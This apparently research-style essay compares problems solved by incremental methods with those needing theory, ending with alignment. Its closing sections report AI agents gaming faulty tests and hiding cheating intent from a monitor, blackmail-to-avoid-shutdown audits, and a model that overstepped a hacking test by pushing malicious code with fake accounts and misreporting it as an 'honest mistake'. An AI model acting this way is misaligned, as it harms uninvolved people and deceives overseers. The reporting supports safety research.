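Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century without a unifying theory of air safety. Engineers, regulators and airlines removed one cause of accidents after another, using flight recorders, independent investigations and confidential reports of near misses.

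Theory contributed to parts of this work. In the early 1960s Paul Paris and his colleagues found that a crack in metal lengthens on each flight by roughly

C(S√a)^m

where a is the length of the crack, S is how much the stress changes during the flight, and C and m are constants that engineers fit to tests. For aluminium, m is often about 3, so doubling the stress makes a crack grow eight times as fast. With this formula, an airline can inspect often enough to find a crack before it becomes dangerous. Since 1978 American rules have required new airliner designs to stay safe with undetected cracks until the next inspection. The formula describes one crack, however. In 1988 many small cracks joined up in an old Boeing 737 over Hawaii and tore off part of its roof. A flight attendant died, and the industry learned to look for that too.

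This record is evidence against a strong form of the guarantee claim. People can be justifiably confident in a technology that no single theory covers if they have enough experience with it under the conditions in which they will use it.

Boiler makers and airlines could learn this way because even their worst accidents left the rest of society able to investigate and try again. They also had to find the cause. An Indian inquiry blamed the first Comet crash, near Calcutta in 1953, on a thunderstorm, and that is still the official explanation. The Naples wreck lay too deep to recover, and the minister told Parliament that the court of inquiry could give no definite answer about the cause (Hansard, 1955). If the Elba wreck had sunk as deep, investigators would have had only the tank test to go on. Learning also took time, with the first ASME code appearing two centuries after Newcomen's engine.

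### Whether a bomb would ignite the air

Nobody could use trial and error to find out whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Edward Teller raised the possibility at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942. A bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the argument against this, which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up in 1946.

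1. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy.
2. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays. The atmosphere is transparent to these, so they carry the energy away.
3. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists therefore assumed that they fuse about as often as their size allows, and that every fusion releases as much energy as possible.
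4. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor.

The safety factor was very large at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, but no bomb could get the air that hot. The report estimated that a reaction would need a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to sustain itself. Heating just the nuclei in that ball to 100 billion degrees would take about 9 × 10^19 joules, equal to 22,000 megatons of TNT. The Manhattan Project's first atomic bomb, tested at the Trinity site in July 1945, released about 0.02 megatons. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

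The written report came in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Before the test, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, had estimated that the danger was very small, but he too had no measurements of the reaction. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The report's argument shows that ignition can't happen if the physics is right, but it doesn't yield a probability.

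The remaining risk was therefore that the physicists had made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg generalized this point in 2010. Suppose a safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. That adds a risk of one in a million, however small a risk the argument implies. The 1946 report acknowledged the problem by calling for more work, because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

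This case supports the claims about first attempts and guarantees more clearly than any other here. A failure would have left no chance for another attempt, and only theory could give anyone a good reason to expect the test to be safe.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, some of them gravely ill, and 28 American servicemen. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September.

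Most histories say the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they supposedly treated the heavier one, lithium-7, as inert, although fast neutrons can turn it into tritium, which fuses easily. The story is plausible because physicists at Los Alamos raised their estimate of how readily this reaction happens more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say the story is false. When they and their Los Alamos colleagues simulated the bomb with modern programs, they found that lithium-7 added little to the explosion. The rival laboratory at Livermore independently got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculation misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but think nobody may ever fully know. So the lesson people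 drew from this accident for decades was probably wrong.

Bravo shows that theory may not be enough, though it doesn't count against the first-attempt claim. The designers understood fusion well enough to make a new type of bomb explode on its first test, but not to predict its power to within a factor of two. The ignition argument was more reliable because it required only an upper limit on the energy gained, so Teller and his colleagues could make the most dangerous assumption about whatever they didn't know. Bravo's designers couldn't do this because they needed an accurate figure.

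### Shannon's limit

Theory can also set a limit long before anyone knows how to reach it. In 1948 Shannon proved that a noisy channel can carry at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second, where B is the range of frequencies it uses, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. For a telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, the limit is about 29,900 bits a second. Below the limit, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes. Above it, no code can.

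Shannon proved that good codes exist by showing that a code chosen at random is probably good, but he gave no practical way to decode one. If each message is 500 bits long, the receiver may have to compare the signal with 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, possibilities. Engineers worked on more structured codes, which were easier to decode but fell well short of Shannon's limit.

In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which needed only about 17% more signal power than Shannon's minimum. Two simple decoders work on the same message and pass their best guesses back and forth until they agree. The inventors found this method largely by experiment, and many specialists didn't believe the results until they had reproduced them. Robert Gallager had invented another family of codes in about 1960 that could perform as well, but decoding them took too much computation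 at the time, and most people forgot them. Theorists later worked out why both kinds perform so well, and in 2001 a team used that understanding to design a Gallager code that came within 1% of the minimum power in simulations.

Shannon's theorem supports the guarantee claim in one respect, since no amount of testing could have shown that every possible code must fail above the limit. It supports the success claim less. Engineers knew from the theory how much they could still gain, but the breakthrough came from experiment and faster computers.

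### Ciphers and proofs

Cryptographers face an adversary who looks for the one case they overlooked, so a good average result is not enough. Shannon proved in the 1940s that the one-time pad is perfectly secure, but its key has to be as long as all the messages it protects combined. Practical ciphers use short keys, so an attacker with unlimited computation could break them by trying every key. Their designers can only hope to make the attack take too long.

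For most of history, people trusted a cipher until someone broke it, then repaired it. As late as 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke the basic version in 1982. Merkle had already proposed disguising the numbers several times, and offered $1,000 to anyone who could break that version. Ernest Brickell broke it in 1984 and collected the money.

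Michael Rabin had shown a way out of this cycle in 1979. His cipher squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. He proved that anyone who can reliably undo this can also find the two primes. Mathematicians had studied that problem for centuries without finding a fast method. Suppose n is 77 and somebody has a program that breaks the cipher.

1. Choose a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves 23 when divided by 77.
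2. Give the program 23. Four numbers below 77 have a square that leaves 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program returns one of them, and it has no way to know which one you chose.
3. If it returns 45, subtract 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it returns 32, the difference is 22, which shares the factor 11. The other two answers reveal nothing, so choose a new number and try again.

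Each attempt works half the time, so the program would soon reveal the primes even if n had hundreds of digits. Proofs of this kind are called reductions. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali added a mathematical definition of secrecy, which requires that an attacker with limited computing power learn nothing useful about the original message from the encrypted one. Cryptographers could then prove that a scheme meets the definition, assuming a certain problem is hard.

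The proofs don't rule out every attack. Rabin's reduction becomes an attack if an attacker can trick the key's owner into decrypting numbers the attacker has chosen, because the owner then takes the place of the program. A proof may also rely on a problem that turns out to be easy. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a US standard, in about an hour on a single processor core by solving the problem its designers had assumed to be hard. Some proofs are wrong. OCB2, an international standard, had a security proof published in 2004, but in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a mistake in the proof and a way to forge messages. A proof about a formula also doesn't cover the machine that computes it. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them.

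Some of the most widely used ciphers don't have a security reduction. People trust AES, the US standard since 2001, because cryptographers have attacked it in public for more than twenty years without finding a practical way to break it. Its designers published it before anyone depended on it, when a successful attack would have done no harm.

Cryptography therefore supports the guarantee claim, with qualifications. Reductions ended much of the cycle of breaking and repairing schemes, but each guarantee holds only against the attacks it was defined to cover, and cryptographers came to trust AES without such a guarantee.

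### Software with a proof

Programmers can also prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues did this for CompCert, a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing compilers with millions of random programs and finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code. CompCert's errors were all in parts that the proof didn't cover, and six processor-years of testing found none in the part it did cover.

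An Australian team finished a similar proof in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took some 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of work. In a later trial for DARPA, professional hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not use it to break into the rest, because seL4 kept the parts separate.

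These results support the guarantee claim, since years of ordinary testing had left serious errors in the other compilers. As in cryptography, the remaining failures came from the assumptions behind the proofs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across networks of computers and found 16 bugs, all of them in the specifications, the verification tools or the unproved code that connected the systems to the outside world. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read protected memory, and seL4, like other operating systems, needed a fix on those machines.

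AI systems that can write a proof as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis should make verified software much cheaper, but developers will still have to state correctly what the software should do. Mathematicians can write the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines and had agreed on its meaning for over a century. The specification for seL4 took nearly 5,000 lines, even though its developers knew exactly what they wanted.

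## What separates the problems that yielded from those that did not

A computer can judge any proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lenat had no such check on Cyc's common sense, and the physicists at Los Alamos couldn't set fire to the atmosphere a few times for practice. Differences like these may explain why scaled incremental methods solved some problems and not others. Six conditions seem to matter:

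1. Score: people can measure success cheaply, and a better score really means a better result.
2. Attempts: people can fail many times without much harm.
3. Data: there are plenty of examples to learn from.
4. No adversary: the target stays put, and nobody is trying to make the method fail.
5. Theory: people already have a theory they can draw on.
6. Average: good performance on average is enough, without a guarantee for every case.

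The entries below describe each task as people originally set it.

| Case | Score | Attempts | Data | No adversary | Theory | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Solved |
| Speech recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Solved |
| Translation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Solved |
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Solved |
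| Weather forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Solved to a useful standard |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Solved |
| ARC puzzles | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly solved, late |
| Driverless cars | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Solved in some cities, late |
| Safe boilers and airliners | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Solved over many decades |
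| Attack-resistant image classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not solved |
| Earthquake prediction | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Not solved |
| Cyc | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Failed |
| Simulated human brain | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Failed |
| Whether a bomb would ignite the air | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Settled by theory |
| Secure ciphers | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Solved within limits, largely by theory |
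| Verified software | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Solved within its assumptions, by proof |

The amount of existing theory is a poor guide to which problems yielded. Programs mastered Go with almost no theory, while seismologists know a good deal about faults and still can't predict earthquakes. Whether researchers could fail safely is also a poor guide, since Lenat's team could and still didn't solve its problem.

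### Entries open to dispute

Chess and Go are marked "yes" for "no adversary", even though both games have an opponent, because "adversary" here means someone who studies a particular program to find its weaknesses. Researchers who did this to the Go program KataGo beat it almost every time. If the task had been never to lose to a weak player, the entry for Go would be "no" and Go would count as unsolved.

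Whether problems in mathematics have yielded is more contentious. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and reuse. Until recently nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore say that OpenAI has only answered the Navier–Stokes question, not really solved it. They also think it is at least as serious a failure when an argument conveys a grand idea but doesn't establish that the result is true.

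The entry is "yes" because the experts were predicting when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean can check whether somebody has. If the aim is understanding, the entry should be "no", because no computer can yet score insight. Even for proofs, Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it brings a proof of the theorem any closer. Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians could evaluate success or failure on a whole problem but had no comparable way to evaluate partial progress.

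For language, "Partly" in the theory entry refers to the information theory that Jelinek's group brought to the problem, not to anything a network learns for itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar distinction in a 2018 lecture, which Robert Wright recalls in a book excerpted in Fortune (2026). Hinton said that a system works much better with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever", then corrected himself, saying that the trained system has lots of linguistic knowledge but people didn't put it there.

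The data column is the least objective. AlphaFold 2 learned from the structures of roughly 100,000 proteins. That is far less data than language models train on, and it counts as plentiful mainly because it turned out to be enough. Earthquake prediction is marked "no" because seismologists have recorded millions of small earthquakes but very few of the large ones that people want to predict.

### Tao's account of mathematics

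In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October 2026, Tao (2026) named three features to explain why mathematics had proved so open to AI.

1. Proofs are objectively verifiable. Mathematicians disagree about which problems are interesting, but they broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one written in a language such as Lean.
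2. Proofs are easy to put in digital form. Nobody has to build anything, collect measurements or run an experiment to find out whether a proof works.
3. There is a large, high-quality record to learn from, because an enormous amount of the mathematical literature is available digitally.

By contrast, Tao called AI's performance inadequate on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. Subjective tasks do not meet the score condition, and tasks with little data do not meet the data condition. When a task does not depend on the real world, attempts are safe and take few resources.

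Chess, Go and speech recognition fit the account easily, and so does the failure of Cyc, which had neither an objective test nor a record to learn from. Protein structure and weather fit only if the second feature is changed so that it is enough for somebody to have already turned the problem into data, even if that took decades. Both depend heavily on the physical world, but crystallographers and meteorologists had already taken the measurements and stored the results. Driverless cars came late partly because developers had to keep collecting data on real roads.

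Language models translate very well, even though two good translators will produce different versions of the same page and the usual automatic score is only a rough guide to which is better. Evidently, a subjective task can yield if people have left enough examples of it.

A problem can have all three features and still not yield. Building image classifiers that resist small changes to a picture is one example. The pictures are digital and plentiful, and a computer can score every answer, but the problem remains unsolved because it involves attackers. Some problems in mathematics also remain unsolved. The number theorist Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, wrote that OpenAI's October release of more than 700 papers had made "barely a dent" on the general problems of functoriality and reciprocity, which are central to the Langlands program. Those problems are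 as digital and checkable as the ones OpenAI solved. Tao likewise said that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remained unsolved, even with massive spending on computation.

Tao thinks AI companies prioritized mathematics over other uses because it has these features, so some of the success is due to the money and attention that followed. A field without these features might have done better with the same investment. But the Human Brain Project and Cyc were both well funded, and neither reached its original goal.

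Tao was explaining a success that had already happened. He had planned the lecture for May under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but wrote on his blog that he changed it significantly because of recent events.

### What a list of overturned predictions can prove

The table is biased toward hard problems that people still talk about, and a prediction that failed spectacularly makes a better story than one that held up. Newspapers will quote the man who predicted that computers would take a hundred years to beat people at Go, but hardly anyone records the cases where engineers said they needed a theory, waited for it and then used it.

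The size of this effect matters a great deal. Suppose someone can remember ten theory-first claims, and eight of them were overturned. Suppose also that people are four times as likely to remember a claim if it was overturned, with a 40% chance compared with 10%. Then the eight remembered failures come from 8/0.4 = 20 claims, and the two remembered successes come from 2/0.1 = 20. The true share of overturned claims is 20 out of 40, or one half. In general, if a share s of the remembered claims were overturned, and those are k times as likely to be remembered, the true share is

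(s/k) / (s/k + 1 − s)

With s = 0.8, the answer is 67% if k is 2 and 29% if k is 10. Nobody has measured k for theory-first claims. It could be below 1 in some fields, since people remember Cyc for its failure.

Vague claims cause a different distortion because nobody can score them. McCarthy never said how new an idea had to be to count as one of his breakthroughs, so we can't tell whether his claim was overturned or upheld. Bar-Hillel looks worse because he was unusually precise. A list of scored claims therefore over-represents people who were precise.

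The list also leaves out unsolved problems, which works against the theory-first side. Solving a problem without a theory refutes the claim that it needs one, but while the problem stays open, no number of failed attempts confirms the claim. Ordinary forecasts have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a large 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, but only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those were the short-term questions, and forecasters who do well on them may not do well on the rest.

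Reports of AI successes have the same problem. Tao told Patel that AI had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that when researchers ran AI tools on every problem, the success rate was only 1 or 2% per problem. At 2%, a company that tries 1,000 problems can announce 20 solutions and leave out 980 failures. AI has improved a lot since March, so the rate is out of date, but companies still have an incentive to publish only their successes.

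### How forecasters have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

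Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would do so by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced its result on Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

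One of his mistakes was to misjudge what steady progress looks like. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first jump and expects two more points each time will predict 12% after five intervals, when the score will actually be 64%.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks.

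Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Experts predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. It reached that standard in 2025. Across all subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

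Earlier studies rated experts' AI predictions poorly, partly because of an error. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, and experts seemed to do no better than non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this last result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also judged experts unreliable on dates. They studied five well-known cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgment.

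Whether forecasters look too hopeful or too cautious depends largely on who is in the sample. The known public predictions of human-level AI from before 1980 were mostly too early. But in the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and most of them seem to have expected it after 2014. Optimists were more likely to publish. The same bias affects AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the "loudest" predictions. Four of the five it had settled by September were too optimistic, including Hinton's that radiologists would become obsolete. Five predictions are weak evidence, but they point the opposite way from Todd's.

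The period also matters, because people were pushing back their dates for human-level AI during the years when language models began to improve quickly. Open Philanthropy describes a 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that combined survey forecasts for human-level AI had moved later since 2016, mostly to between 2040 and 2070.

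The forecasters who best predicted AI's abilities mostly extended trends. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes their success to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. The same people did worse on politics and culture, where this method often can't be used or gives the wrong answer. It can also fail on technical questions, as it would have for anyone who extended the ARC trend in mid-2024.

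### Too slow is not the same as needing a theory

Almost none of these forecasters were asked whether AI needed a new theory. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. A forecaster could have chosen that date because they believed that computers were too expensive, that companies adopt new tools slowly, or that things usually take longer than their promoters say. If AI arrives much sooner, that will show the date was wrong without refuting any claim about theory.

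Predicting when a problem will be solved is different from predicting how. McCarthy insisted that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs but allowed that they might take only five years. An early success built on a deep new idea would have proved him right. Hsu correctly predicted a champion Go machine within ten years but was wrong about how it would work.

The two doubts tend to go together, because a person who thinks an essential idea is missing has reason to expect delay. Todd's results are therefore some evidence that fewer ideas were missing than people assumed. They are much weaker evidence than a case in which an expert named the missing theory and someone then solved the problem without it.

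### How well the conditions predict

In 15 of the table's 16 cases, incremental methods solved the problem without a new unifying theory exactly when data was plentiful and there was no adversary. The exception is ARC, where each puzzle gives the solver only a few examples. A rule that replaces plentiful data with at least a partial score also fits 15 cases. It handles ARC correctly but wrongly predicts success with earthquakes. So the cases can't show whether data or a score matters more. The two usually come together, since a large record of correct answers provides both.

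Luck could explain some of this. For each of the six conditions, a rule can require a "yes", require at least a "partly", or leave the condition out, so there are 3^6 − 1 = 728 rules to choose from. If the 16 outcomes were coin tosses, any one rule would get at least 15 right with probability 17/65,536. The chance that at least one of the 728 would do so could be as high as 19%.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case turned out, and can easily settle doubtful entries to fit the rule. For instance, if the millions of small earthquakes counted as plentiful data, the first rule would fail in another case. The adversary condition is also there largely because image classifiers and ciphers would otherwise be hard to explain.

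People named some of these conditions before the results came in, which counts in the conditions' favour. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira stressed plentiful examples in 2009, before neural networks transformed speech recognition and translation and about a decade before AlphaFold 2. Tao listed his three features after the Navier–Stokes result but six weeks before the Riemann proof. Those features correctly identified mathematics as a field where AI would do well, but they did not identify the next problem to be solved, which Tao still thought was out of reach.

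Unsolved problems would test the two rules more fairly. Both rules predict that functoriality, which Calegari says AI has barely touched, will yield to the methods that worked elsewhere in mathematics. They differ on whether short-term earthquake prediction will yield, and neither predicts when a problem will be solved.

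## How alignment compares, on the evidence so far

Alignment is also unsolved, so the two rules make a prediction about it, which depends on whether people can check what the AI does. A programmer can check a short AI-written program by reading and running it, but nobody can check research that way if only a far more capable system understands it.

| Condition | Work people can check | Work people can't check |
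|---|---|---|
| Score | Partly | No |
| Attempts | Yes | Disputed |
| Data | Yes | No |
| No adversary | Partly | Disputed |
| Theory | No | No |
| Average | Partly | No |

The adversary entry for checkable work is only "partly" because some users try to trick models into misbehaving. For work people can't check, the entry depends on the model itself. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would be an adversary created by its developers' own training.

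Both rules predict that incremental methods will fail on work people can't check. For checkable work, they predict success only if "partly" is enough on the adversary entry. Researchers who expect incremental methods to work mostly think that progress on checkable work will carry over to the rest, or that AI can help people check more of it.

### Approval and intention

Developers can't write down everything they intend, so they train models on what people approve of. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

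1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a number, r. It treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores two points more than B, people should choose A about 88% of the time.
3. Training adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

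Developers also reward models for passing automatic checks, such as tests for a computer program. Either way, the reward depends on what the rater or test can detect, which may not be what the developer wanted.

Suppose an agent can't do a task. If it admits this, it gets a reward of 0.3. If it fakes success, it gets 1 when nobody notices and 0 when somebody does. If the probability of getting caught is d, faking earns 1 − d on average, so training favours faking whenever d is below 70%. If developers subtract a point for every fake they catch, faking earns 1 − 2d on average, and training favours it only when d is below 35%. Heavier penalties and better detection both help, but neither discourages fakes that nobody can detect.

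Penalizing a model for cheating can also teach it to hide its intent. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read an agent's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. After heavy training with the second model's verdict as part of the reward, the agent still cheated but no longer wrote down that it meant to.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

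Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which following the instructions conflicted with winning approval. One test in each problem was faulty, so every correct program failed it. He told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, but an automatic check labelled any program that passed the visible tests "accepted".

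Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. He then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

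Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the warning came after acceptance, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the record carried no label.

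In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. An accepted cheat also shows an agent how to pass the test, so some agents may have copied the method rather than taken the label as permission. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

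Even so, a developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, but in some teams the model cheats almost every time. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. According to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, bad behaviour seems to have spread through a group of OpenAI agents that shared a message board, though the agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

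### Improvement from one model to the next

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that planned to automate alignment research, and moved to Anthropic when OpenAI disbanded it. In early 2025 he wrote an internal memo because he was worried about alignment. The first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people, and more such training was coming. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) wrote that the memo had not held up.

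His main evidence comes from automated audits. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as a shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor tries to get the target to misbehave, and a third model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5. Anthropic also made training data aimed at one group of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, and these failures fell to almost zero and stayed there.

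The improvement continued for a while. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports failure rates on a test of destructive actions of 25% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In a risk report, Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, but added that the model sometimes took worrying steps to get round obstacles and, being more capable, was better at working around restrictions.

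Incremental methods produced a similar record in speech recognition, where a shared score let small gains add up. But speech recognition systems could be scored against known transcripts, whereas Leike calls the audits "very imperfect". Anthropic also uses the audits to guide its training, so they may become less reliable as developers optimise for them.

### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could break into simulated computer networks, having left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of its 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

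XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means, then looked for software that the target network might be downloading. It chose a project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer objected to the code, the model called it an "honest mistake" and tried to put it back. Nobody accepted the code, and AISI found no actual harm.

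During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that the developer was a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known that the developer was real. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added facts to Mythos 5's summary showing that the developer was a real, uninvolved person. They then let the model continue in a full simulation, and separately asked it about the developer.

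Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person once about four facts were added, but it attacked in every run, even with 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause harm.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project as a sign that the developer was an AI, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they couldn't inspect the training.

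Yudkowsky and Soares distinguished between an AI that knows what people want and one that cares about what they want. Mythos 5 could say what was wrong with the attack and carried it out anyway. But the study contains no evidence of a hidden long-term goal, and a strong drive to finish tasks seems like something developers could train away.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked for the main reason it gave when it didn't.

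| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
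| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

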